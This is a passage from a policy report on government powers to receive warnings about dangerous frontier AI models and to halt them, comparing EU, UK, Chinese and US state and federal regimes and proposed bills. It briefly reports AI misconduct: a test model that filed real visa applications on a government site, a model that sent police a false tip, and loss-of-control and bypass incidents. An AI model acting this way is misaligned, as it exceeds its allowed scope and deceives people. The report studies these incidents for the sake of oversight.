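The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since an efficient model can be more capable than a larger one. But it is easy to count, and the Commission does not have to wait for the developer to run and interpret a test.

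Once a model is in the systemic-risk group, the developer must test it, reduce its risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific reporting deadlines, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

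Three articles of the Act set out what the Commission can do next.

- **Article 91** lets it demand documents and information.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate the model when the documents are not enough, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
- **Article 93** lets it request that the developer comply with its duties, add mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require mitigations if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

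A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that matched Anthropic's turnover from the third quarter of 2026 in all four quarters of a year, the maximum would be about $2 billion. A developer that withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation can be fined up to the same limit.

The Commission would probably take longer to act than the US Commerce Department, which acted within hours in June. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before deciding, though it can shorten this in an emergency. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" and, instead of giving an order, accept binding commitments, which a developer with a weak case has good reason to offer.

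The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, mainly to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. It did not propose to delay or weaken the powers in Articles 91 to 93. No order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is publicly known. The Commission can ask for documents without announcing it, so it may have used Article 91 already.

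The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can do little about an incident inside a laboratory unless it involves a model already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, had gone on general sale on 9 July, but the more capable model involved had not. The Act also covers only the European market. If the Commission ordered a hosted model off that market, an American developer could keep selling it elsewhere, and attackers outside Europe would still have access.

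### Britain tests by invitation

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute, part of the government's technology department, tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

No British statute requires a developer to submit a model or to act on the institute's findings. The institute can tell the company about a weakness, brief ministers or publish its results, but the company can still release the model. Ministers can block takeovers of AI companies under a 2021 law on national security and investment, but that power does not cover releasing a model to customers. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill.

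The arrangement gives developers little reason to hide things from the testers, who cannot punish them. It also lets the institute tell developers about problems in time to fix them. But developers can withdraw access whenever they want, and most of them are American. When the US export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable, British users lost it too, though their own government had made no decision about the model. Among the leading developers, a British law would have the most influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

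### China's filing before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Filing works much like approval, because officials examine the company's tests and can reject them. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

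A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, try at least 1,000 of them on the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those it tries. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. None concerns a model's ability to design a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control but is not binding.

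Chinese officials can make a company explain its training data and algorithms, order it to correct a fault and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services that do not comply blocked. China therefore has the strongest control over release of any jurisdiction described here, but its tests mostly cover what a chatbot tells the public. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Because the measures regulate services, it is unclear what a developer must do before it publishes weights for others to run.

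### The systems compared

| System | What triggers notice | Deadline | What officials can order | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident; risk assessments of models in internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; assessments every three months | Nothing that affects the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours | Nothing that affects the model | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
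| California, unfair competition and public nuisance | None; the state must bring a case and prove it | None | A judge can order changes to the company's practices, including testing | Up to $2,500 per violation of the unfair competition law; loss of profits |
| European Union, AI Act | A model meets the test for systemic risk; a serious incident | Two weeks for the model; "without undue delay" for the incident | Provide documents or access, add mitigations, restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
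| Britain, AI Security Institute | None; developers choose to share models | None | Nothing | None |
| China, Interim Measures | Launch of a service that could influence public opinion | Before launch | Correct a fault or suspend the service | Warnings, and fines under other laws |

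## Proposals to pair notice with a power to act

California can fine a developer that hides a dangerous incident but cannot hold back its model, and federal officials have had to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Several proposals would give officials a power designed for acting on warnings about dangerous models. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). None has yet given a federal official the power to delay a model because of what it can do.

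### Four proposals and where they stand

In July 2026, three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Rasser proposed that Congress create an agency to review the security of AI models and give it new legal authority for emergency remedies. The agency would need enough money and staff, and safeguards against capture by the industry or by whoever holds political power. He also wants it to work towards mutual recognition, under which allied countries accept each other's reviews.

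One objection is that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the June episode already looked like capture, because the government acted against Anthropic within about a day of Amazon's report, on claims that no public body was known to have checked. He wants the same process to apply to every leading developer, without presuming that Anthropic's account of its safeguards is correct.

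His diagnosis is sound, but an agency alone would not have prevented the June order. The Commerce Department already had a testing centre but published no assessment from it. A new agency would change the result only if the law required officials to use its findings.

Two bills contain more detail. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It went to the Commerce Committee that day, and LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, lists no later action.

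In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July the pair turned one part of it into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

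If this Congress does not pass the bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will die and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. To become law, they would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The White House fact sheet on Executive Order 14409, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down" approach.

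The latest proposal is *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security on 18 November. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such checks matter most for orders about what a company does in private.

### What triggers the power

Both bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California uses. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, exceeding that threshold is enough to require a developer to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what the department requests, which may include the code, training data and weights. Nobody may deploy a model without complying. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

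The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. The catastrophe must be a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, attacks without meaningful human oversight or evades control. The word "impending" should let the secretary act before a release, but a developer could still argue that its safeguards keep the risk from being imminent.

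The bill is weaker on early warning than on the power to respond. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including a loss of control that hurt nobody, so the break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover, would probably have counted. But a test result is not an incident, and a developer may publish its safety report on a new model as late as the day of release, so a warning like OpenAI's of 7 August would remain largely voluntary.

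Two provisions partly fill this gap. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The verifier's report is the bill's best source of early notice because it does not depend on the developer's willingness to disclose the risk.

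Neither bill would make it easy to adjust the 10²⁶ figure as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise it but not lower it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under the House bill, the commerce secretary would decide, with advice from a new under secretary for AI security but without needing that official's agreement. This is a weakness if the aim is to keep politics out of the decision, as Rasser wants. The argument for it is that an elected president's cabinet should answer for a decision that could cost a company billions. A duty to publish any disagreement, as the biosecurity board did in 2012, would keep the secretary in charge and make it harder to ignore the experts.

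The evidence rules are stricter than anything that applied in June. A lasting order requires written findings of fact. If the department has published test methods, it must apply them and attach the results. At a hearing, it must show the developer everything it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A first, provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, so officials could act on a bypass report before repeating the test themselves.

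The Senate bill provides for more thorough testing. The Energy Department would run classified tests in which the attackers are as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and would arrange outside assessments where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks. But no official would then decide whether the model could be released, because the ban on deployment depends only on whether the developer takes part.

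The sponsors presumably see this as a first stage. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and it would develop options, including nationalisation, for use if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, welcomes the bill as a foundation that would keep the government informed, and finds only small flaws in it. The bill would be less useful to an official who faces a dangerous model next month.

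### How long a delay lasts and what it can require

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no delay period. A developer that has not supplied requested material cannot release its model, so the department could in effect prolong the wait by asking for more. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and provides no procedure for appeal. A developer that thought the requests were a pretext would have to sue under general administrative law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

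The FRONTIER Act sets out two kinds of order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing one, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to allow time for it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asked in time, the order lapses seven days after that decision or on day 45, whichever comes first.

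A final order can replace the provisional one and lasts 90 days. The secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must withdraw it when the developer meets them. A developer can apply for withdrawal at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. These rules address a complaint about the June controls, which Commerce can bring back without published criteria.

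The secretary can also issue a narrower order than a ban, that applies only to certain customers, uses or ways of reaching the model, or only while a named safeguard is missing. With such an order, Commerce could have required Anthropic in June to block Fable from coding tasks until it had a filter for the reported bypass. The secretary must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, but can stop a model even if no such action exists.

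Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. That is about 5% of daily sales for a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison would probably deter executives more.

### Who may appeal, and the loss of other powers

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge paused it. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. This delay is a weak point if judges treat a model as speech, because the *Freedman* safeguards require the government to seek a prompt court ruling. An order would also cut off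 the developer's customers, but the bill gives them no hearing of their own.

As a concession to developers, the procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use the Defense Production Act or emergency powers for that purpose, and a developer could sue to stop them if they tried.

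A future secretary could try to evade the clause by citing the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and arguing that the clause did not apply. Because it covers any action that rests "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, a judge would have to decide what the officials' real reason was. The clause might also cover informal requests like the one over GPT-5.6, but a ruling that such a request is unenforceable would add nothing, since the company was always free to refuse.

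The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for AI developers, apparently including the main parts of the California and New York laws. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the override. It would leave generally applicable state laws alone, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. It is less clear whether California could adopt the emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's advisers recommended. Shutdowns are not among the three subjects the bill reserves, but it might block a state shutdown power that was tied to an audit.

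### How the agencies would work together

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

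The Force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, which was supposed to fill in a practice government form, had found the real form on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

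The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). According to the White House, participants did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were to run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives had signed with Trump.

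Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, is designing the process developers will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He also led the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic. Rasser recalls that Michael publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar". Michael knows the technology and the companies, but a developer may hesitate to report its failures candidly to an official it is in dispute with.

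The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the practices define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks through its operator's limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but a jailbreak does not, because a person caused it. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, and to find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. They also accept reports of near-misses.

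The difficulty Hoefer sees is that the most useful report shows what the company knew and when, which is also what a prosecutor or plaintiff would want. Notice can come late even when a company conceals nothing. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July. The company noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

These definitions cover only what a model has done, so a dangerous ability found in an ordinary test counts as neither a control incident nor a near-miss. To respond to such a finding, officials would still have to combine the Force with the mechanisms of Executive Order 14409, roughly as follows.

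- **Convening.** Clayton, as chair of the Force, could call the agencies together. The Treasury and the national cyber director could also do so, because the June order gave them leading roles. No public document says who would prevail.
- **Testing.** The NSA would run the order's cyber benchmark, and CAISSI could test for other dangers under its agreements with developers.
- **Warning.** The Treasury's clearinghouse would handle the flaws the model had found. Its jobs include confirming them and deciding which repairs come first, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).
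- **Restricting.** The Commerce Department holds the export controls, but its secretary is not among the Force's four leaders.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that infrastructure operators and AI companies join the clearinghouse voluntarily. The clearinghouse can tell a water utility which flaw to repair first, but it cannot require the repair. The warning can go out on the first day, but a decision to restrict the model would take longer because it needs evidence and the agreement of a department outside the Force's leadership.

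### Twenty-seven days under two bills

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, tells the government that its new hosted model can probably take over a power company's network without help. It plans to release the model in 27 days, the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the limited launch. Larkfield is large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and its staff already use the model. The table assumes that each bill has become law and that its testers or verifiers are in place.

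| Day | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield gives notice. The Energy Department asks for the weights and training data | Larkfield gives notice. The under secretary orders an extra assessment by the verifier |
| 12 | Government testers use the model to break into a copy of a power network | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk and has 72 hours to refer it |
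| 15 | Testing continues | The secretary receives the referral and gives Larkfield a chance to fix the problem |
| 20 | The department recommends a stronger filter | Larkfield adds a filter, and the verifier gets round it |
| 22 | Larkfield declines the advice | The secretary serves a provisional order that bars general release but lets vetted defenders use the model |
| 24 | No further step available | Larkfield asks for a hearing |
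| 27 | Larkfield may release the model | The release does not go ahead |
| 54 | The model is on sale | Deadline for the hearing decision. The secretary can issue a final order |
| 61 | The model is on sale | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |

The Senate bill gives the government a lot of information but little power to act on it. If Larkfield hands over everything and takes part in the tests, it can sell the model on day 27, even though the testers have broken into the copied network. The only doubt is whether Larkfield could sell it then if the tests were unfinished. The department might argue that releasing the model early was a failure to participate, and Larkfield would reply that the bill requires it to take part in the tests but not to wait for them to end.

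The FRONTIER Act stops the release, but the schedule depends on the verifier because the bill sets no deadline for an extra assessment. If the verifier needed 26 days, the secretary would have one day left and would probably act without first allowing a chance to fix the problem. If the verifier found the evidence inconclusive, the secretary could still issue a provisional order but would have little evidence to defend it at the hearing.

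A mistaken order would be expensive. If the secretary issued a final order on day 54, it could run until day 144, nearly four months after the planned release. By then the model might be out of date. Larkfield could shorten the delay by meeting the order's conditions, which would require the secretary to withdraw it.

The 27 days are also shorter than the 30 days of government access that the voluntary review allows, so under today's arrangements officials would have to hope that Larkfield waited. Under any of these systems, they could use the 27 days for repairs. The clearinghouse could confirm the flaws the model had found and help power companies patch them. If it finished that work in time, the secretary would have less reason to keep the order in force.

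The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and gives developers a year to hire one after the first suitable verifier is licensed. The emergency power has no waiting period, so for at least the first year the secretary could stop a model without the independent evidence that the bill intends to inform that decision.

### Limits that remain

Either bill can affect an open-weight model only before its release. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban covers publishing weights, and the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary forbid it. An order under the FRONTIER Act also covers modified copies and later models trained on the original's answers, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using and altering them.

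Foreign developers pose a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act covers any company operating in American commerce, which on paper includes a Chinese developer that sells its model to Americans, but the secretary could not enforce an order to stop training in Hangzhou. An order might reach an American cloud company that knowingly helped deliver the model. Some American customers would then lose access, while customers in other countries would be unaffected. Rasser's mutual recognition could help with British or European developers, but it needs a partner government that shares the aim.

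The two bills differ on use inside the company. The Senate bill's ban starts when a model leaves the developer's custody, so staff and automated agents could use it throughout testing. The House bill lets the secretary restrict internal use and even development. Such an order would be hard to check because nobody outside the company sees the work. A verifier with access to staff and records could confirm that a training run had stopped, but would have more trouble noticing that one team had kept working. Martin and Kelly's insistence on constraints that outsiders can audit has the most practical value for orders like this.

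Stopping all internal work could also delay the remedy, because Larkfield's engineers need the model to build and test a better filter. The secretary could allow for that by restricting only some uses. No order helps if the developer does not know it has a problem, as OpenAI says happened during the Hugging Face break-in.

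## Risks of giving governments the power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary could keep a leading product off the market for months. Anthropic, the only developer whose models a binding US order has taken off the market, supports such a power in principle. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) quotes a company statement that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent statutory process. Critics doubt that officials would follow such a process, and some of the evidence from 2026 supports them.

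### Punishing disfavoured companies

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts that an agency with the power to approve models would punish companies that politicians dislike. He says the Food and Drug Administration has sometimes imposed extra reviews for political reasons, and he thinks the danger is greater for AI because people use it to produce speech. In October 2026, he added in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

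The best evidence for his fear is Judge Rita Lin's finding that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation. The June export order is weaker evidence. Frazier argues that other developers with similar models should have received letters too, but two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

However, officials punished Anthropic through a procurement law and a social media post, without using any power to stop a model. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval, but he thinks the present informal system may be worse, because a formal agency has to give technical reasons, publish them and hear objections. He wants Congress to write a statute limited to significant risks.

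A statute of that kind would restrain careless officials more than vindictive ones. Most leading models have some weakness that a determined tester can find, so officials could investigate a critic's model thoroughly, leave a friendly company's model alone, and issue an order that contains only true statements.

### Who controls the testers

The evidence for a stop order would come partly from the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

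This fits an earlier account in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

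Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Officials who want to delay a release would therefore supervise the people whose tests might justify the delay. They could also soften a bad result for a company the president favours. Some critics fear that the centre will tone down its findings to please the industry.

The centre is in a poor position to resist pressure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice.

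Some people welcome the closer relationship because it could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also get test results to decision-makers faster in an emergency. Neither benefit requires the centre to keep its results from the public. Federal car-safety researchers, by comparison, publish their crash-test data, which makes it harder for a politician to bury a bad result.

### Secret rules and interested accusers

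In September, 28 groups, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the White House to publish its review framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that rules shown only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework's text and the legal reasoning behind it.

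A company that knows the requirements can prepare for them months ahead and plan its launch around the review, while a newcomer might not learn them until its model fails. So far this advantage is mostly theoretical, because the framework exempts open-weight models and few small companies build closed models near the threshold. Officials also have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to answer them. The groups accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but want to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

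In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of asking the government for a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that keep competitors out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published proposals for regulating AI days before the June order. If Anthropic was seeking favours, it got very little. The general concern is still sound, because a large company can afford a review more easily than a small one. The FRONTIER Act reduces that problem by requiring only the largest developers to hire an outside verifier.

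Accusations against a model may also come from its developer's competitors. Amazon, whose researchers reported the weakness in Fable, sells AI models of its own. But it had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter came from the company, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon therefore had a lot to lose from the shutdown, but the next competitor to report a weakness may not.

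Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said this kind of information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer, but officials could have consulted their own independent experts before sending the letter. Ignoring rivals would be a mistake, because they have the skill and the motive to find real weaknesses. Officials can respond to a rival's report by running a test, and wait for the result before issuing a lasting order.

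### Mistakes and lost customers

A mistaken order takes a model away from people who did nothing wrong, as happened to the defenders who lost Mythos 5 in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that, until Congress acts, American developers' main products can disappear with little warning. The number of customers who have left as a result is hard to measure.

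Fortune (2026) reported in August that American models accounted for about 30% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models, down from roughly 70% a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for more than 60%. At first sight, the June order seems to have caused this shift.

The shift began earlier, though. In April, Digital Applied's *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026* (2026) put the Chinese share above 45%, up from less than 2% a year before. In July, Forkast put it at 46.4%, so the size of any change after June depends on whose count is right. Price is a better explanation. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), whereas DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* also calls cost the simplest explanation.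 OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so their choices are a poor guide to what a bank with a long contract will do.

European companies have reacted slowly. Marchandon reported for Reuters on 22 June, in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, that the restrictions were pushing large firms to spread their work among suppliers faster. Siemens, Renault and Orange all use American, European and Chinese models, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Analysts quoted there say most European businesses still choose models on performance and value for money.

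In July, the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, surveyed 5,600 German firms (summarised by Kiara, 2026, on the website European Cloud). Some 88% used American cloud services, software or AI, but only 32% thought their dependence very risky. Of those aware of the risks, 42% planned no countermeasures. Before the June order, about half of the German companies in another survey feared losing access to American software and platforms (heise's *Digital Sovereignty*). The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the order increased the fear.

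Investment figures are no clearer. The French developer Mistral raised €3 billion in September, up from €1.7 billion a year earlier, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). European worries about American control may have helped, but investors were putting more money into AI almost everywhere.

The evidence suggests that one 18-day shutdown led foreign customers to hedge but drove few of them away. Repeated shutdowns could do more damage. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the June order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Because that order singled out foreigners, it probably caused more resentment than a safety order covering everyone would. But a hospital in Lyon that relied on a stopped model would lose access to it under either kind of order.

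Foreign rivals could also catch up while a model is off the market. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days, about four and a half months, so a Chinese company might match a model before the orders expired. If the orders let the American developer continue its research, the developer would lose sales but not necessarily its technical lead. Defenders would also have had 135 days to prepare for a capability that would have reached the public anyway.

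### Officials who keep the model

Leicht's August essay *Locked Down* argues that security officials are gradually gaining control over advanced AI. Executive Order 14409 lets officials examine new models early, and Leicht expects them to find something alarming in each one. They can delay a release without forbidding it by finishing the tests late. Once the evidence is classified, only people with clearances can question it, which gives the intelligence agencies a reason to ask for more responsibility.

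He also thinks this control could last. Governments failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy it, but advanced AI depends on chips and data centres that a state can monitor. A government with the best models could use them to watch everyone else's AI development.

According to Leicht, officials have already stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk. But Anthropic itself had chosen not to release Mythos Preview publicly, so the agency's use of it does not show that officials deprived the public of the model.

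Governments already keep many dangerous things from the public, and a model that could help design a pathogen may belong among them. If officials have no say, company leaders, whom voters cannot remove, decide who gets the strongest models. Leicht accepts much of the security case but would divide the power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He argues that if outside evaluators become better at testing than the National Security Agency, the government will have less reason to give the work to intelligence officials.

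### Reasons not to look

Developers run most of the tests that lead to a warning. If a bad result can bring a stop order, a company has a reason to test less, choose easier tests or delay writing down what it finds. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. In June the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the government's reactive approach had a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

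OpenAI's later conduct does not fit that prediction well. It released GPT-5.6 in July and published its warning about Astra eight weeks after the order against Anthropic. Leicht sees pressure in the opposite direction. He thinks no sensible developer will now risk surprising the government with a release, which gives companies a reason to speak early. No law has yet tied a company's own test result to a stop order, so neither effect has had a real trial.

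Lawmakers can make hiding a dangerous test result riskier for a company than reporting it. They can fine companies that conceal results, protect employees who report them and require tests by outsiders. They can also base review on the computing power used in training, as the EU and the two American bills do, because a developer can't avoid that trigger by declining to run a test. These measures help less when nobody thinks to run the test that would reveal the danger.

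### The risk of having no such power

Without a proper power to stop a model, officials will use whatever else is available. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that the government may have wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do so. If so, the lack of a domestic power is one reason foreign customers and Anthropic's foreign staff became the formal target. Mowshowitz argues more generally in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that governments that don't prepare reasonable rules end up improvising worse ones in a crisis.

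Congress can also legislate badly if it waits for a crisis. Leicht cites the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hurriedly after the attacks of September 2001 and which gave the executive more power. He would therefore accept an imperfect bill passed soon, and he prefers the FRONTIER Act.

Giving officials a better tool would not guarantee that they behave better. The June order was embarrassing and legally doubtful, which may discourage them from repeating it. A lawful 45-day order would be easier to defend, so they might use it more often. They might also keep using the cruder tools alongside it. The FRONTIER Act would rule that out for catastrophic risk, but the Pentagon could still exclude a supplier on other grounds.

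The case for letting a government stop a model is strongest just before the developer publishes the model's weights, because officials cannot reverse a mistaken release the way they can end a mistaken delay.

### What safeguards can and cannot fix

| Safeguard | Objections it answers best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Secret rules that favour large companies; orders that no developer could have foreseen | Developers train models to pass the tests without making them safer |
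| Deadlines | Officials who delay a release by never finishing the tests | Officials rush a decision, or the developer withholds material until time runs out |
| Independent review | Political motives; exaggerated reports from rivals; pressure on government testers | Judges defer to claims of national security, or evaluators depend on the companies that pay them |
| Automatic expiry | Restrictions that outlast the danger; the cost of a mistaken order | Officials renew orders out of habit, as presidents renew national emergencies |

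The safeguards work better together. An expiry date does little to limit an order if officials can renew it on the same evidence, so each renewal needs a new test and someone outside the government to check it. Published standards also help courts, because a judge can compare the order with a rule that existed before it was issued.

Selective investigation is difficult to prevent. A law could require officials to run the same tests on every comparable model before issuing a final order against one of them, but officials would still decide which model to investigate first. In an emergency, they could issue a provisional order before testing the others.

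No safeguard in the table solves the problem of foreign dependence. Published standards would make American decisions more predictable, but a customer in Germany would still have no vote in them and probably no hearing. Only alternative suppliers or an agreement between governments would reduce that dependence.

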